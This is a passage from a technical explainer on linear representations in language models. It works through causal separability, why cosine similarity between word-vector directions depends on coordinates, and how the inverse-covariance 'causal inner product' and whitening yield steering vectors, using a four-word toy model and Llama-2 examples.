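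Both changes raise the combined probability of "queen" and "reine" from 11.9% to 88.1%. Adding (2, −2) multiplies both words' probabilities by 7.4, so the French share of the female words stays the same. The French share of the male words also stays the same, so the pair meets both conditions. Adding (2, 0) breaks the second condition because it multiplies the probability of "queen" by 4.2 and that of "reine" by 31. It also raises the combined probability of the French words from 11.9% to 50%. The context-side direction of gender in this model is therefore (1, −1), or any positive multiple of it.

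### The lemma that links the two directions

A lemma gives the general rule for any concept Z that is causally separable from W:

λ̄(W) · γ̄(W) > 0 and λ̄(W) · γ̄(Z) = 0.

The proof uses two contexts λ₀ and λ₁ that meet the definition's conditions, and considers only the four words that combine the values of W and Z. If W = 1, the word must be "queen" or "reine", so P(Z = 1 | W = 1) is the probability of "reine" within that pair. By the measurement theorem, its log-odds are α λ · γ̄(Z). The definition requires this probability to be the same for both contexts, so (λ₁ − λ₀) · γ̄(Z) = 0.

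The inequality follows from writing the odds of "queen" against "king" as the odds of female against male multiplied by P(English | female) / P(English | male). The definition keeps the second factor fixed and requires the first to rise, so the odds of "queen" against "king" also rise. By the measurement theorem, (λ₁ − λ₀) · γ̄(W) > 0. Since λ₁ − λ₀ is a positive multiple of λ̄(W), both results also hold for λ̄(W).

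In the four-word model, (1, −1) has a dot product of 2 with the gender step (2, 0) and 0 with the language step (1, 1), as the lemma requires. The context-side direction of language is (0, 1), which has a dot product of 1 with (1, 1) and 0 with (2, 0).

The lemma also shows that the context-side direction for changing one concept depends on the directions of the other concepts, so pairs of male and female words alone cannot determine it for gender. If the language step were (0, 1) instead of (1, 1), the gender step would still be (2, 0), but its context-side direction would be (1, 0).

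### What adding the vector changes

The intervention theorem describes what happens when a researcher adds c λ̄(W) to a context vector λ. For a separable concept Z, the log-odds of Y(W, 1) against Y(W, 0), for example "roi" against "king", become

α (λ + c λ̄(W)) · γ̄(Z) = α λ · γ̄(Z) + α c λ̄(W) · γ̄(Z).

By the lemma, the last term is zero, so the choice between French and English does not depend on c. For the concept itself, the log-odds of Y(1, Z) against Y(0, Z), such as "queen" against "king", become

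α λ · γ̄(W) + α c λ̄(W) · γ̄(W).

By the lemma, the last term is positive when c is positive, so the log-odds rise linearly with c and the probability of "queen" within the pair rises towards 1. In the four-word model, adding c(1, −1) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2c and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. Adding c(2, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 4c, but also raises those of "roi" against "king" by 2c.

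All these statements are about the choice within a pair, and they do not determine a word's probability in the whole vocabulary, because a word outside the pairs can gain or lose probability at the same time. Suppose the four-word model also had a comma, which has neither gender nor language, with the vector (2, −1). At the context vector (−1, −1), the comma has a probability of 22% and "queen" 8.2%. Adding (2, −2), a context-side direction for gender meant to make the output female, raises the comma to 94% and lowers "queen" to 4.7%. The theorem still holds, because "queen" has gone from 0.14 times as likely as "king" to 7.4 times as likely.

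The definition of the context-side direction refers to the probability that W = 1 but does not specify how to treat words that have no value of W, and the proof of the lemma considers only the four words. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in the earlier theory that Park, Choe and Veitch had worked on, where constant differences between logits do not guarantee constant probabilities. They give the text "He is my", for which "father", "mother" and "friend" are possible next words. An ideal change from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" alone, but the intervention theorem does not guarantee that the probability of "friend" stays the same.

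### How demanding are the assumptions?

The restriction to binary concepts is mainly a simplification. A researcher can study a concept with several values, such as language, by comparing two values at a time: French and German, then French and Spanish. A later extension of the theory treats these concepts as a whole.

The assumption that one output word reveals the value of every concept is harder to justify. "Table" is both an English and a French word, so it does not show whether the output is English or French. Models also produce tokens, which can be parts of words. The tokenizer of Llama-2, the model that Park and colleagues used in their main tests, splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the model has no single unembedding vector for "princess". They left such words out. They could not remove a second problem, which is that the same token can be used in different words. "Est"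 is French for "east" but also the first token of "estuary", so one vector has to represent both. They report that this adds a lot of noise to their results. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) extends the approach to words of several tokens.

Better tokenizers would not help with concepts that have no word pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives truthfulness as an example. True and false statements can end in any words, so no list of tokens defines the difference. The truth directions that Marks and Tegmark found in middle layers therefore have no counterpart under the unembedding-side definition.

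Exact parallelism is a strong requirement. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) proved in *All or None* that the differences for two word pairs are parallel, in the part of the space that affects predictions, if and only if the log-odds within one pair are a fixed multiple of the log-odds within the other for every possible text. If the step from "king" to "queen" is exactly parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" and points the same way, then any text that makes "queen" more probable than "king" must also make "woman" more probable than "man". The text "In chess, the most powerful piece is the" should make "queen" more probable than "king", but it gives no obvious reason for "woman" to be more probable than "man".

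Parallel differences need not be meaningful. Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between random strings of letters and digits could also be parallel. Parallelism shows a regularity in the model's probabilities, but a researcher has to look at the words to decide whether that regularity corresponds to a concept.

Real models satisfy the condition only approximately, as Park and colleagues acknowledge before testing it. Larger steering vectors increase the resulting error, so a deviation that hardly matters for a small change can matter a lot for a large one. Suppose "roi" were at (1.2, 1) instead of (1, 1), so that its step from "king" was slightly off the language direction. Adding (2, −2) would then raise the log-odds of "roi" against "king" by 0.4 instead of leaving them unchanged. Adding (10, −10) would raise them by 2, making "roi" 7.4 times as likely relative to "king"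 as before.

The converse of the lemma, that the two dot-product rules are enough to identify the context-side direction λ̄(W), requires another assumption. In a space of d dimensions, there must be d − 1 other concepts that are each causally separable from W, and their unembedding-side directions must form a basis together with γ̄(W), which means that every vector in the space is a unique weighted sum of these d directions. Each of these other concepts Z gives one equation, λ̄(W) · γ̄(Z) = 0. Together the equations restrict λ̄(W) to a single line, and the condition λ̄(W) · γ̄(W) > 0 selects one of the line's two directions.

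The four-word model has two dimensions, so the concept of language alone is enough to determine the direction for gender. The Llama-2 model in the tests has 4,096 dimensions, so the converse would require 4,095 separable concepts, each with its own linear representation. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts. Even if the other 26 were all separable from gender, their equations would leave a subspace of at least 4,070 dimensions. The intervention theorem's conclusions hold for any vector in that subspace that has a positive dot product with γ̄(W), but two such vectors can have very different effects on everything the 26 concepts do not cover.

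Researchers also can't easily bypass the equations by comparing texts. The definition requires pairs of contexts that differ in their predictions about one concept and agree on all separable ones. Park and colleagues say such pairs are difficult to find in practice. In their experiments, they instead used the causal inner product to calculate the context-side directions from the unembedding-side ones.

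Finally, the proofs hold only at the last layer. Lee and colleagues argue that the three meanings of "linear" can fit together at other layers too. If a researcher measures a feature by the dot product of an internal vector with v, then adding αv to that vector raises the measurement by α‖v‖², where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This is true at any layer, but also for any vector v, including a random one. It describes only the measurement, and doesn't show whether later layers respond to the change or whether other concepts stay fixed.

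## Why can ordinary cosine similarity mislead?

Two models can agree on the probability of every next word and still have different cosine similarities between the same two unembedding-side directions, such as those for gender and language. This matters because researchers often measure the angle between such directions, usually by cosine similarity, and take a cosine near zero as a sign that a model represents the two concepts separately. The theorems in the previous section are unaffected because they use products of context vectors with differences between unembedding vectors, not the angles between these directions.

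### The same predictions with different angles

Park and colleagues show this with a change of coordinates. Choose an invertible matrix A and a fixed vector β. Replace every unembedding vector γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and every context vector λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. The new logit of a word y is

(A⁻ᵀλ(x)) · (Aγ(y) + β) = λ(x) · γ(y) + λ(x)ᵀA⁻¹β.

The first term on the right is the old logit, because A⁻¹ and A cancel. The second term adds the same number to every word's logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

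The table applies this to the four-word model from the previous section. Here β is zero and A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), so A⁻ᵀ has the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| queen | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| reine | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Context vector | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Logits, in the same order of words | 0, −2, −2, −4 | 0, −2, −2, −4 |
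| Gender step | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Language step | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Cosine between the two steps | 0.71 | 0 |

This context vector does not change, but others do. For example, (1, −3) becomes (1, −1), while the logits stay at 0, 2, −2 and 0.

A different matrix, with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1), gives a cosine of −0.89 between the gender and language steps, again with the same predictions. If two directions are not parallel, A can be chosen to give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. But parallel steps stay parallel under every A, so the step from "king" to "queen" still matches the step from "roi" to "reine". The definition of the unembedding-side direction relies only on this parallelism.

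The vector β matters when researchers compare word vectors directly instead of comparing the differences between them. In the original model, the cosine between "queen" and "roi" is 0.71. Adding (1, 1) to every unembedding vector raises it to 0.89 without changing any of the model's predictions.

All of these versions score equally on the training objective, because it depends on the vectors only through the probabilities. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect calculations with the ordinary dot product to be meaningful, and introduce the causal inner product to resolve the ambiguity.

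### Probes and displacements

The change of coordinates also alters the angle between the direction for measuring gender and the direction for changing it, because A acts on the first and A⁻ᵀ on the second. The two directions are (2, 0) and (1, −1) in the original model, with a cosine of 0.71, and become (2, 0) and (1, 0) after the change, with a cosine of 1.

Suppose a researcher steers the model by adding the measuring direction, (2, 0), to the context vector (−1, −1). In the original version, as the previous section showed, this makes the output more French as well as female. In the new version, it changes only the gender. The same procedure has different effects on the two versions, even though they make the same prediction for every text.

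Cosine similarity can mislead because a steering vector and a probe are different kinds of object, although a computer stores each as a list of d numbers. A steering vector is a step from one position to another, while a probe is a rule that turns a position into a number. Similarly, an order for 2 kilograms of flour and 3 litres of milk can be written as two numbers, and so can the prices per kilogram and per litre. Multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results gives the bill. If the shop switches from kilograms to grams, the amount of flour becomes 1,000 times larger and its unit price 1,000 times smaller, so the bill stays the same. The cosine between the order and the price list would change with the units, so it isn't a meaningful measure of how they are related.

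If a change of coordinates turns every internal vector h into Bh, a displacement v becomes Bv, but a probe w must become B⁻ᵀw to give the same readings. In mathematical terms, the displacement is a vector and the probe is a dual vector.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions, no rule can convert probes into displacements consistently in all coordinate systems, except the one that always returns zero. In two dimensions, for example, the probe that reads only the first coordinate is unchanged by doubling the second coordinate or by adding the first coordinate to the second. A consistent rule would have to assign this probe a displacement (a, b) that both operations also leave unchanged. The doubling requires b = 0 and the addition requires a = 0, so the displacement must be zero.

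An inner product supplies the missing rule by pairing each probe with the one displacement whose inner product with any vector equals the probe's output on that vector. Under the ordinary dot product, the displacement has the same coordinates as the probe. If B is a rotation, it preserves this pairing because B⁻ᵀ equals B. If B instead doubles every coordinate, the displacement doubles in length and the probe halves, so they still point the same way but their lengths no longer match.

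### One hypothesis or a family?

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different objects. Some are about displacements or probes, and others are about subspaces of several dimensions. None of these claims requires an inner product, but much of the evidence for them consists of cosines and lengths, which do.

They ask researchers to specify four parts of any such claim:

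- the group, which is the set of coordinate changes that count as new descriptions of the same representation;
- the object, such as a displacement, a probe or a subspace;
- the procedure that extracts the object from the model's internal vectors;
- the predicate, which is the property that the researcher asserts of the object.

When a member of the group changes the coordinates, the procedure's output must change correspondingly, and the predicate's truth value must stay the same. Yao and colleagues consider three groups, each contained in the one before.

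| Coordinate changes in the group | What they preserve | Measurements that become meaningful |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Parallel lines, dimensions of subspaces | Whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling and shifts | Angles as well | Cosine between two directions |
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths as well | Size of a steering vector |

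Suppose a researcher claims that a model's sentiment direction is orthogonal to its truth direction, where each direction is a difference between two average vectors. Subtracting averages is compatible with the largest group of coordinate changes, but orthogonality is not, so the claim holds only relative to the second group. A claim that holds under a larger group is stronger. The procedure for finding a direction can also narrow the group without the researcher noticing. For example, researchers often fit probes with a penalty on large weights, and the size of the weights depends on the coordinates.

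The analyses that Yao and colleagues audited include one by Bhalla and colleagues (2024), who compared steering vectors with probe weights by cosine similarity and added both to internal vectors. On this account, the comparison makes sense if the researcher accepts that angles are meaningful. Adding the probe weights to internal vectors also assumes that the weights' length is meaningful.

Cosine similarity can also mislead in attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between positions. The model computes a query vector at one position and key vectors at earlier ones, and the dot product of the query with a key determines how much the model draws on that earlier position. KeyDiff, a method from 2025, saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the cosines between them. If we multiply the second coordinate of every key by 10 and divide the second coordinate of every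 query by 10, the dot products between queries and keys stay the same, but the cosine between the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) falls from 0.71 to 0.10. KeyDiff can therefore discard different tokens in two models that behave identically when all keys are kept. Many models use rotary position encoding, which limits these changes but still allows different pairs of coordinates to be rescaled by different amounts.

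Yao and colleagues do not dispute that KeyDiff works in practice, but they object to explaining its success by angles that can change while the model's function stays the same. They suggest measuring the distance between two keys by how much swapping one for the other would change the attention scores, averaged over the model's actual queries. This distance is the same in every version of the model.

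### Which changes can a real transformer make?

The architecture constrains which group a researcher can choose. If two sets of weights compute the same function, a claim about that function has to hold for both. Yao and colleagues therefore require the group to include every change of coordinates that the architecture can realise without altering the output. For the residual stream, that set appears to be much smaller than the softmax argument suggests. The softmax argument lets the context vectors take any values, but a transformer has to compute them and normalises them just before the output.

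Llama-2 and many other models use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, the gain. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT*, a paper on compressing models, that one can rotate the whole residual stream of such a transformer without changing its output. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so dividing by the root-mean-square size has the same effect before or after rotating. The next weight matrix can then undo the rotation. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, the same rotation has to apply from the starting vectors to the output matrix.

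An arbitrary invertible matrix stretches some vectors more than others, so the order of the two steps matters. For this reason, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) restricts its argument to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections). LayerNorm, an older normalization step, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, and so rules out most rotations. But Ashkboos and colleagues show how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model with the same output.

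Rotations preserve angles, so they do not change cosines between displacements in the residual stream. The softmax alone would also allow changes that alter these cosines. The theorem shows that rotations can preserve the function, but it does not rule out other changes to the weights that also preserve it.

RMSNorm's gains make cosine similarity depend on the choice of coordinates at the last layer, where Park and colleagues' theory applies. *QuaRot* (2024) points out that the rotation works only if RMSNorm does no rescaling, so engineers first move the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices, which changes the coordinates. For example, doubling the first gain and halving the first coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves all the logits the same, but it generally changes the cosines between unembedding-side directions.

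Still, the gains cannot produce every matrix A. Normalisation places the vectors on a sphere, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes, and the gains can stretch that sphere only along the coordinate axes. If the four-word model ended in RMSNorm with both gains equal to 1, its context vectors would lie on a circle. The change in the first table would turn that circle into a tilted ellipse, which no choice of gains can produce.

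There is still another way to get a cosine of zero in this model. Rotating everything clockwise by 22.5 degrees puts the gender step 22.5 degrees below the first axis and the language step 22.5 degrees above it. Multiplying the second coordinate of every unembedding vector by 2.41 and reducing the second gain to 0.41 then puts the two steps at right angles without changing the predictions.

Some models use the same table for the starting vectors and the unembedding vectors. Rescaling a coordinate of that table to offset a change in the final gains would also change the starting vectors, so the layers would generally compute something else. A shared table therefore rules out this rescaling, and the remaining rotations do not affect cosines. In models with separate tables, a researcher can remove the ambiguity by multiplying the gains into the unembedding vectors before measuring anything.

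The softmax argument therefore overstates how arbitrary the angles in a real transformer are, but those angles may still be uninformative. A shared table could fix the cosine between gender and language at 0.71, and the two concepts would be just as separable as with a cosine of 0.

### What carries over from one trained model to another

One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people use, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that a property that varies among equivalent sets of weights belongs to one set and the training run that produced it. Anyone who attributes such a property to something more general has to show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do. Their reply seems right, but it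 doesn't undermine a good deal of work, since someone who wants to steer one deployed model needs only that model's geometry.

Some properties would carry over between two models without any such test if the models had exactly the same output distribution. Marconato and colleagues derive these "all or none" properties from a result by Roeder and colleagues (2021). That result applies to two models with the same number of dimensions, d, at least one of which is diverse. A model is diverse if its context vectors span all d dimensions and the differences between its unembedding vectors do too. If the two models give the same probabilities for every text, an invertible linear map turns one model's context vectors into the other's, and a matching map does the same for the differences between unembedding vectors.

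The proof uses the log-odds of d words against one reference word. These d numbers must be the same in both models for every text. In a diverse model, d suitable words give d independent linear equations that determine the context vector. Each model's context vector is therefore a linear function of the same d numbers, and hence of the other model's context vector.

So in this case, the models can differ only by the coordinate changes that Park and colleagues described. If the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman" are parallel in one such model, they are parallel in all of them, but a cosine of 0.71 between the gender and language directions may change from one model to another.

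Marconato and colleagues extend the result to models that are not diverse or that have different numbers of dimensions. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes a way to obtain such models by widening a transformer's residual stream without changing the function it computes. In these cases, a linear map connects only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, and the rest can differ arbitrarily. The third number added earlier to the four-word model recorded tense but did not affect any logit. Another model with the same predictions could store something else there, so a probe for tense could succeed in one model and fail in the other.

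Their main theorem concerns relational linearity, which describes how the context vector changes when a question such as "What is the written language?" is appended to a text such as "All roads lead to Rome". The property holds if, as far as the relevant answers are concerned, the context vector for the combined text is a linear function of the context vector for the original text, plus a constant. If this holds in one model and involves only the parts of the vectors that affect predictions, it holds in every model with the same output distribution. A linear probe on the original text's context vector can then recover the relative probabilities of the answers in each of these models.

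The regularities observed in models are stronger than the theorem guarantees. Researchers often find parallel steps after projecting a model's vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. Large differences in the parts of the vectors that don't affect predictions would dominate such a projection and hide the pattern. Marconato and colleagues infer that those differences are small in practice, either because the models are diverse or because the architecture or training algorithm favours simpler solutions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) consider diversity easy to satisfy because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens but vector dimensions only on the order of thousands.

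The requirement that the distributions be identical is a weakness, because separately trained models do not meet it. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical distributions are not enough. They built pairs of models in which each context vector is closest in direction to the unembedding vector of one word. The second model rearranges the words and moves the context vectors to match. As the unembedding vectors grow longer and the context vectors stay fixed, both models become almost certain of the same word for each text, and the average difference between their predictions shrinks towards zero. However, no linear map connects the two arrangements.

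Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Some models that performed about equally well had substantially different representations. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which gives some reason to expect more agreement among large models. Neither experiment used language models, so these results don't show how much the geometry of language models varies between training runs.

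## How is the causal inner product built and computed?

A causal inner product is an inner product under which the unembedding-side directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal. If we write the inner product as uᵀMv, this means

γ̄(W)ᵀ M γ̄(Z) = 0 for every pair of causally separable concepts W and Z.

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between its word vectors, so Park and colleagues needed a rule for choosing an inner product. They required concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, to have orthogonal directions, and looked for a matrix M that defines an inner product with this property. They chose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which anyone with the model's weights can compute.

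### From word pairs to steering vectors

A causal inner product also converts each unembedding-side direction into the context-side direction of the same concept. The unification theorem states that

λ̄(W) = M γ̄(W), up to a positive factor.

Like the converse of the lemma, the theorem assumes that there are d − 1 other concepts, each separable from W, whose directions form a basis together with γ̄(W).

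To prove it, we check the vector Mγ̄(W) against the lemma's two rules. Its dot product with γ̄(W) is γ̄(W)ᵀMγ̄(W), the inner product of a non-zero vector with itself, which is always positive. Its dot product with γ̄(Z) is γ̄(W)ᵀMγ̄(Z), which is zero by the definition of a causal inner product. Under the basis assumption, only the context-side direction of W satisfies both rules.

Mathematicians call this conversion the Riesz isomorphism. It applies the previous section's pairing of probes with displacements to words and contexts. It matches each step u between two words with the one context vector, Mu, whose dot product with any step v equals the inner product of u and v. Steering a model by adding "queen" minus "king" to a context vector assumes that M is the identity matrix.

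The theorem lets a researcher calculate context-side directions from word pairs, because M supplies the information about other concepts that the pairs lack.

If the basis assumption fails, Mγ̄(W) still satisfies both rules, but other directions may satisfy them too.

### From word statistics to a formula

In principle, a researcher could find M by estimating the directions of many concepts and solving for a matrix that makes every separable pair orthogonal. Park and colleagues consider this infeasible because it takes too many concepts and each direction is hard to estimate. They use a statistical assumption instead. For example, if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary and learn that it is French, we learn little about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

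Let γ be the unembedding vector of a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. "The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" assumes that λ̄(W) · γ and λ̄(Z) · γ are independent for separable concepts W and Z. The proof needs only the weaker condition that their covariance is zero.

Both numbers are logit changes, since adding λ̄(W) to a context vector changes the logit of each word y by λ̄(W) · γ(y). The assumption is therefore that, across the vocabulary, the boost a word gets from gender steering is uncorrelated with the boost it gets from language steering. In the four-word model, the context-side directions are (1, −1) for gender and (0, 1) for language. For "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", in that order, the gender boosts are 0, 2, 0 and 2 and the language boosts are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so their covariance is zero.

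The explicit-form theorem also assumes that a causal inner product exists, with some unknown matrix M, and that there are d pairwise separable concepts whose unembedding-side directions γ̄₁, …, γ̄_d form a basis. Let G be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each scaled so that its inner product with itself is 1. The proof has four steps.

1. The entry of GᵀMG in row i and column j is the inner product of γ̄ᵢ and γ̄ⱼ, which is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. So GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
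2. By the unification theorem, the context-side direction of concept i is Mγ̄ᵢ. The covariance of (Mγ̄ᵢ) · γ and (Mγ̄ⱼ) · γ is γ̄ᵢᵀ M Cov(γ) M γ̄ⱼ. By assumption, it is zero whenever i and j differ.
3. So GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix, and its diagonal entries are positive because they are variances. Call it D⁻¹.
4. Step 1 also gives GᵀM = G⁻¹ and MG = (Gᵀ)⁻¹. Substituting these into step 3 gives Cov(γ) = GD⁻¹Gᵀ, and inverting both sides gives GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G = D.

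Since D is diagonal, the last equation implies that γ̄ᵢᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄ⱼ is zero for any two different concepts in the basis. The inverse covariance therefore defines a causal inner product for these concepts, which can be used in practice even if it differs from the unknown M.

### The choice that remains

A symmetric matrix with d rows has d(d + 1)/2 free numbers, and making d concepts orthogonal to each other imposes d(d − 1)/2 equations. The d numbers that remain free are the diagonal entries of D, one for each concept, and they set the relative lengths of the concepts' directions. For Llama-2, where d = 4,096, the matrix has 8,390,656 free numbers and there are 8,386,560 equations, which leaves 4,096 numbers free.

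Park and colleagues say that they have no principle for choosing D, and take D = I. Then GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G equals GᵀMG, so M = Cov(γ)⁻¹. This gives the two formulas that they use in their experiments:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v and λ̄(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(W).

If D = I, then for every concept W in the basis, the boost that steering along λ̄(W) gives a word has variance 1 across the vocabulary.

The choice of D hardly matters for concepts in the basis, because another D would change only the lengths of their directions and steering vectors and would keep the directions at right angles. But it can change other angles. The change of coordinates in the previous section moved the gender step to (2, 0) and the language step to (0, 2), so the step from "king" to "reine" became (2, 2), at 45 degrees to gender. A different D could triple all lengths along the language axis, which would make that step (2, 6), at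 72 degrees to gender. So the angle between two inseparable concepts, such as English⇒French and French⇒German, depends partly on the choice of D, which is a convention.

The theorem also shows when the ordinary dot product would be causal. If M = I, the columns of G are orthogonal in the ordinary sense. GᵀCov(γ)⁻¹G can then be diagonal only if each column is an eigenvector of Cov(γ), that is, a principal axis of the word vectors. There is no obvious reason for concepts such as gender to lie along these axes.

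### The four-word model again

In the four-word model, "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (3, 1). Their average is (1.5, 0.5). The covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5).

Multiplying the gender step (2, 0) by the inverse gives (2, −2), the vector that changed only the gender in the earlier examples. Here we get it from the four word vectors without comparing contexts. Its dot product with the language step (1, 1) is zero, so the gender and language steps are orthogonal under the causal inner product, although the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. Multiplying the language step by the inverse gives (0, 4), which has a dot product of zero with the gender step.

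The matrix A from the previous section, with rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), made the two steps orthogonal without changing any prediction. The product AᵀA has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5), so it equals the inverse covariance Cov(γ)⁻¹. The causal inner product of two steps u and v is therefore uᵀAᵀAv, which is the ordinary dot product of Au and Av. A is a whitening matrix because it moves the words to the corners of a square with covariance I. Using the causal inner product is thus equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors and then measuring angles in the ordinary way.

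| | Gender | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding-side direction | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Context-side direction from the formula | (2, −2) | (0, 4) |
| Unembedding-side direction after whitening | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Context-side direction after whitening | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The last two rows would agree for any model. Whitening multiplies word vectors by A and context vectors by A⁻ᵀ, so the context-side direction AᵀAγ̄ becomes A⁻ᵀAᵀAγ̄ = Aγ̄, which is also the whitened word-side direction. After whitening, a researcher therefore needs only one vector per concept to both measure and change it.

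Other whitening matrices would work equally well. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) points out that rotating the whitened vectors gives another valid whitening. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes three standard ways to compute a whitening matrix. One uses a triangular factor, as A does here, and another rescales the data along its principal axes. Park and colleagues use the third, the symmetric square root Cov(γ)⁻¹ᐟ². In the four-word model, it sends the gender step to (1.90, −0.63) and the language step to (0.63, 1.90). These are the whitened steps from the table rotated by about 18 degrees, so their lengths and the angle between them are the same.

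Whitening also removes the ambiguity that made cosine similarity unreliable. Suppose someone replaces every unembedding vector γ(y) with Bγ(y) + β, for an invertible matrix B, and adjusts the context vectors to keep the predictions the same. The covariance becomes B Cov(γ) Bᵀ, and a step u becomes Bu. The new inner product of two steps is

(Bu)ᵀ (B Cov(γ) Bᵀ)⁻¹ (Bv) = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

which is the old one. All versions of the model that differ only by such a change therefore agree on the causal angle between gender and language. That consistency holds for any two steps, including steps between unrelated words, so it does not by itself make the angle meaningful.

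### The recipe for a real model

For a model with open weights, the computation has six steps.

1. Take the table of unembedding vectors, with one row per token. In the Llama-2 model that Park and colleagues used, it has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers.
2. Subtract the average row from every row, multiply the transpose of the resulting table by the table itself, and divide by the number of rows. The result is Cov(γ), a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns.
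3. Invert this matrix.
4. For each concept, list counterfactual pairs in which both words are single tokens, and average the differences γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)).
5. Divide the average by the square root of its causal inner product with itself, so that the resulting γ̄(W) has length 1.
6. To compare two concepts, compute γ̄(W)ᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(Z). To steer, compute λ̄(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W) and add a multiple of it to the context vector.

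Computing the causal inner product doesn't require running the model on any text. Feucht contrasts this with ROME, a method for editing facts, and LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, which both use the covariance of activations collected over many inputs. Computing a covariance from the weights takes less compute, and the result depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than on a choice of texts.

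There are often few usable word pairs. Park and colleagues had 63 for noun⇒plural but only 11 for male⇒female and 4 for pronoun⇒possessive. *When Language Representations Interact* applies the same recipe to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B, using translations as the word pairs for 28 contrasts, each between two languages. It describes translations as a practical substitute for ideal counterfactual pairs, since a word and its translation may differ in more than language. The restriction to single tokens also excludes most names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) raises this objection to a later extension of the method, which cannot represent that Babe Ruth was a baseball player because his name takes more than one token.

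### Are there enough separable concepts?

For Llama-2, the proof of the explicit form requires 4,096 concepts, with every pair separable. This condition is stronger than the one for the unification theorem, which allows the other concepts to depend on each other as long as each is separable from W.

Nobody has listed 4,096 such concepts, and the 27 that Park and colleagues studied are not all separable from each other. The 27 directions are not linearly independent either. Six of them are the steps between four forms of a verb, such as "add", "adds", "adding" and "added". The step from "adding" to "adds" is the step from "add" to "adds" minus the step from "add" to "adding", so the six steps cover at most three dimensions. French⇒German, French⇒Spanish and German⇒Spanish are related in the same way and cover at most two. If all the directions were exact, the 27 concepts would cover at most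 23 of the 4,096 dimensions.

Vocabulary size, at least, does not rule out the requirement, because it concerns only two concepts at a time and two binary concepts have four combinations. If the vocabulary had to contain a word for every combination of all the concepts at once, 15 binary concepts would be too many, because they have 32,768 combinations and Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens.

Without the full basis, the proof does not show that Cov(γ)⁻¹ is a causal inner product. The formula is then a reasonable guess that researchers have to test on the concepts whose directions are available.

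Park and colleagues tested the assumption about correlations by computing λ̄(W) · γ and λ̄(Z) · γ for every token in Llama-2's vocabulary. The two numbers were uncorrelated for gender and English⇒French, but correlated for two inseparable concepts, changing a verb to its third-person form and changing a verb to its "-ing" form.

This test adds less than it seems to, because they had calculated the context-side directions with the formula itself. If λ̄(W) = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄(W), the covariance of the two projections is

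γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ Cov(γ) Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z) = γ̄(W)ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄(Z),

which is the causal inner product of the two concepts. The result therefore repeats, in another form, that the two unembedding-side directions are orthogonal under the estimated inner product. An independent test would need context-side directions that come from pairs of contexts.

### Which tokens should count, and how much?

The covariance is an average over the vocabulary, so it depends on which tokens are included and how each is weighted. The table shows how small changes to the four-word model affect the formula's steering vector for gender. The last column, ideally zero, gives the change in the log-odds of "roi" against "king" per unit increase in the log-odds of "queen" against "king".

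| How the covariance is computed | Steering vector for gender | Off-target change |
|---|---|---|
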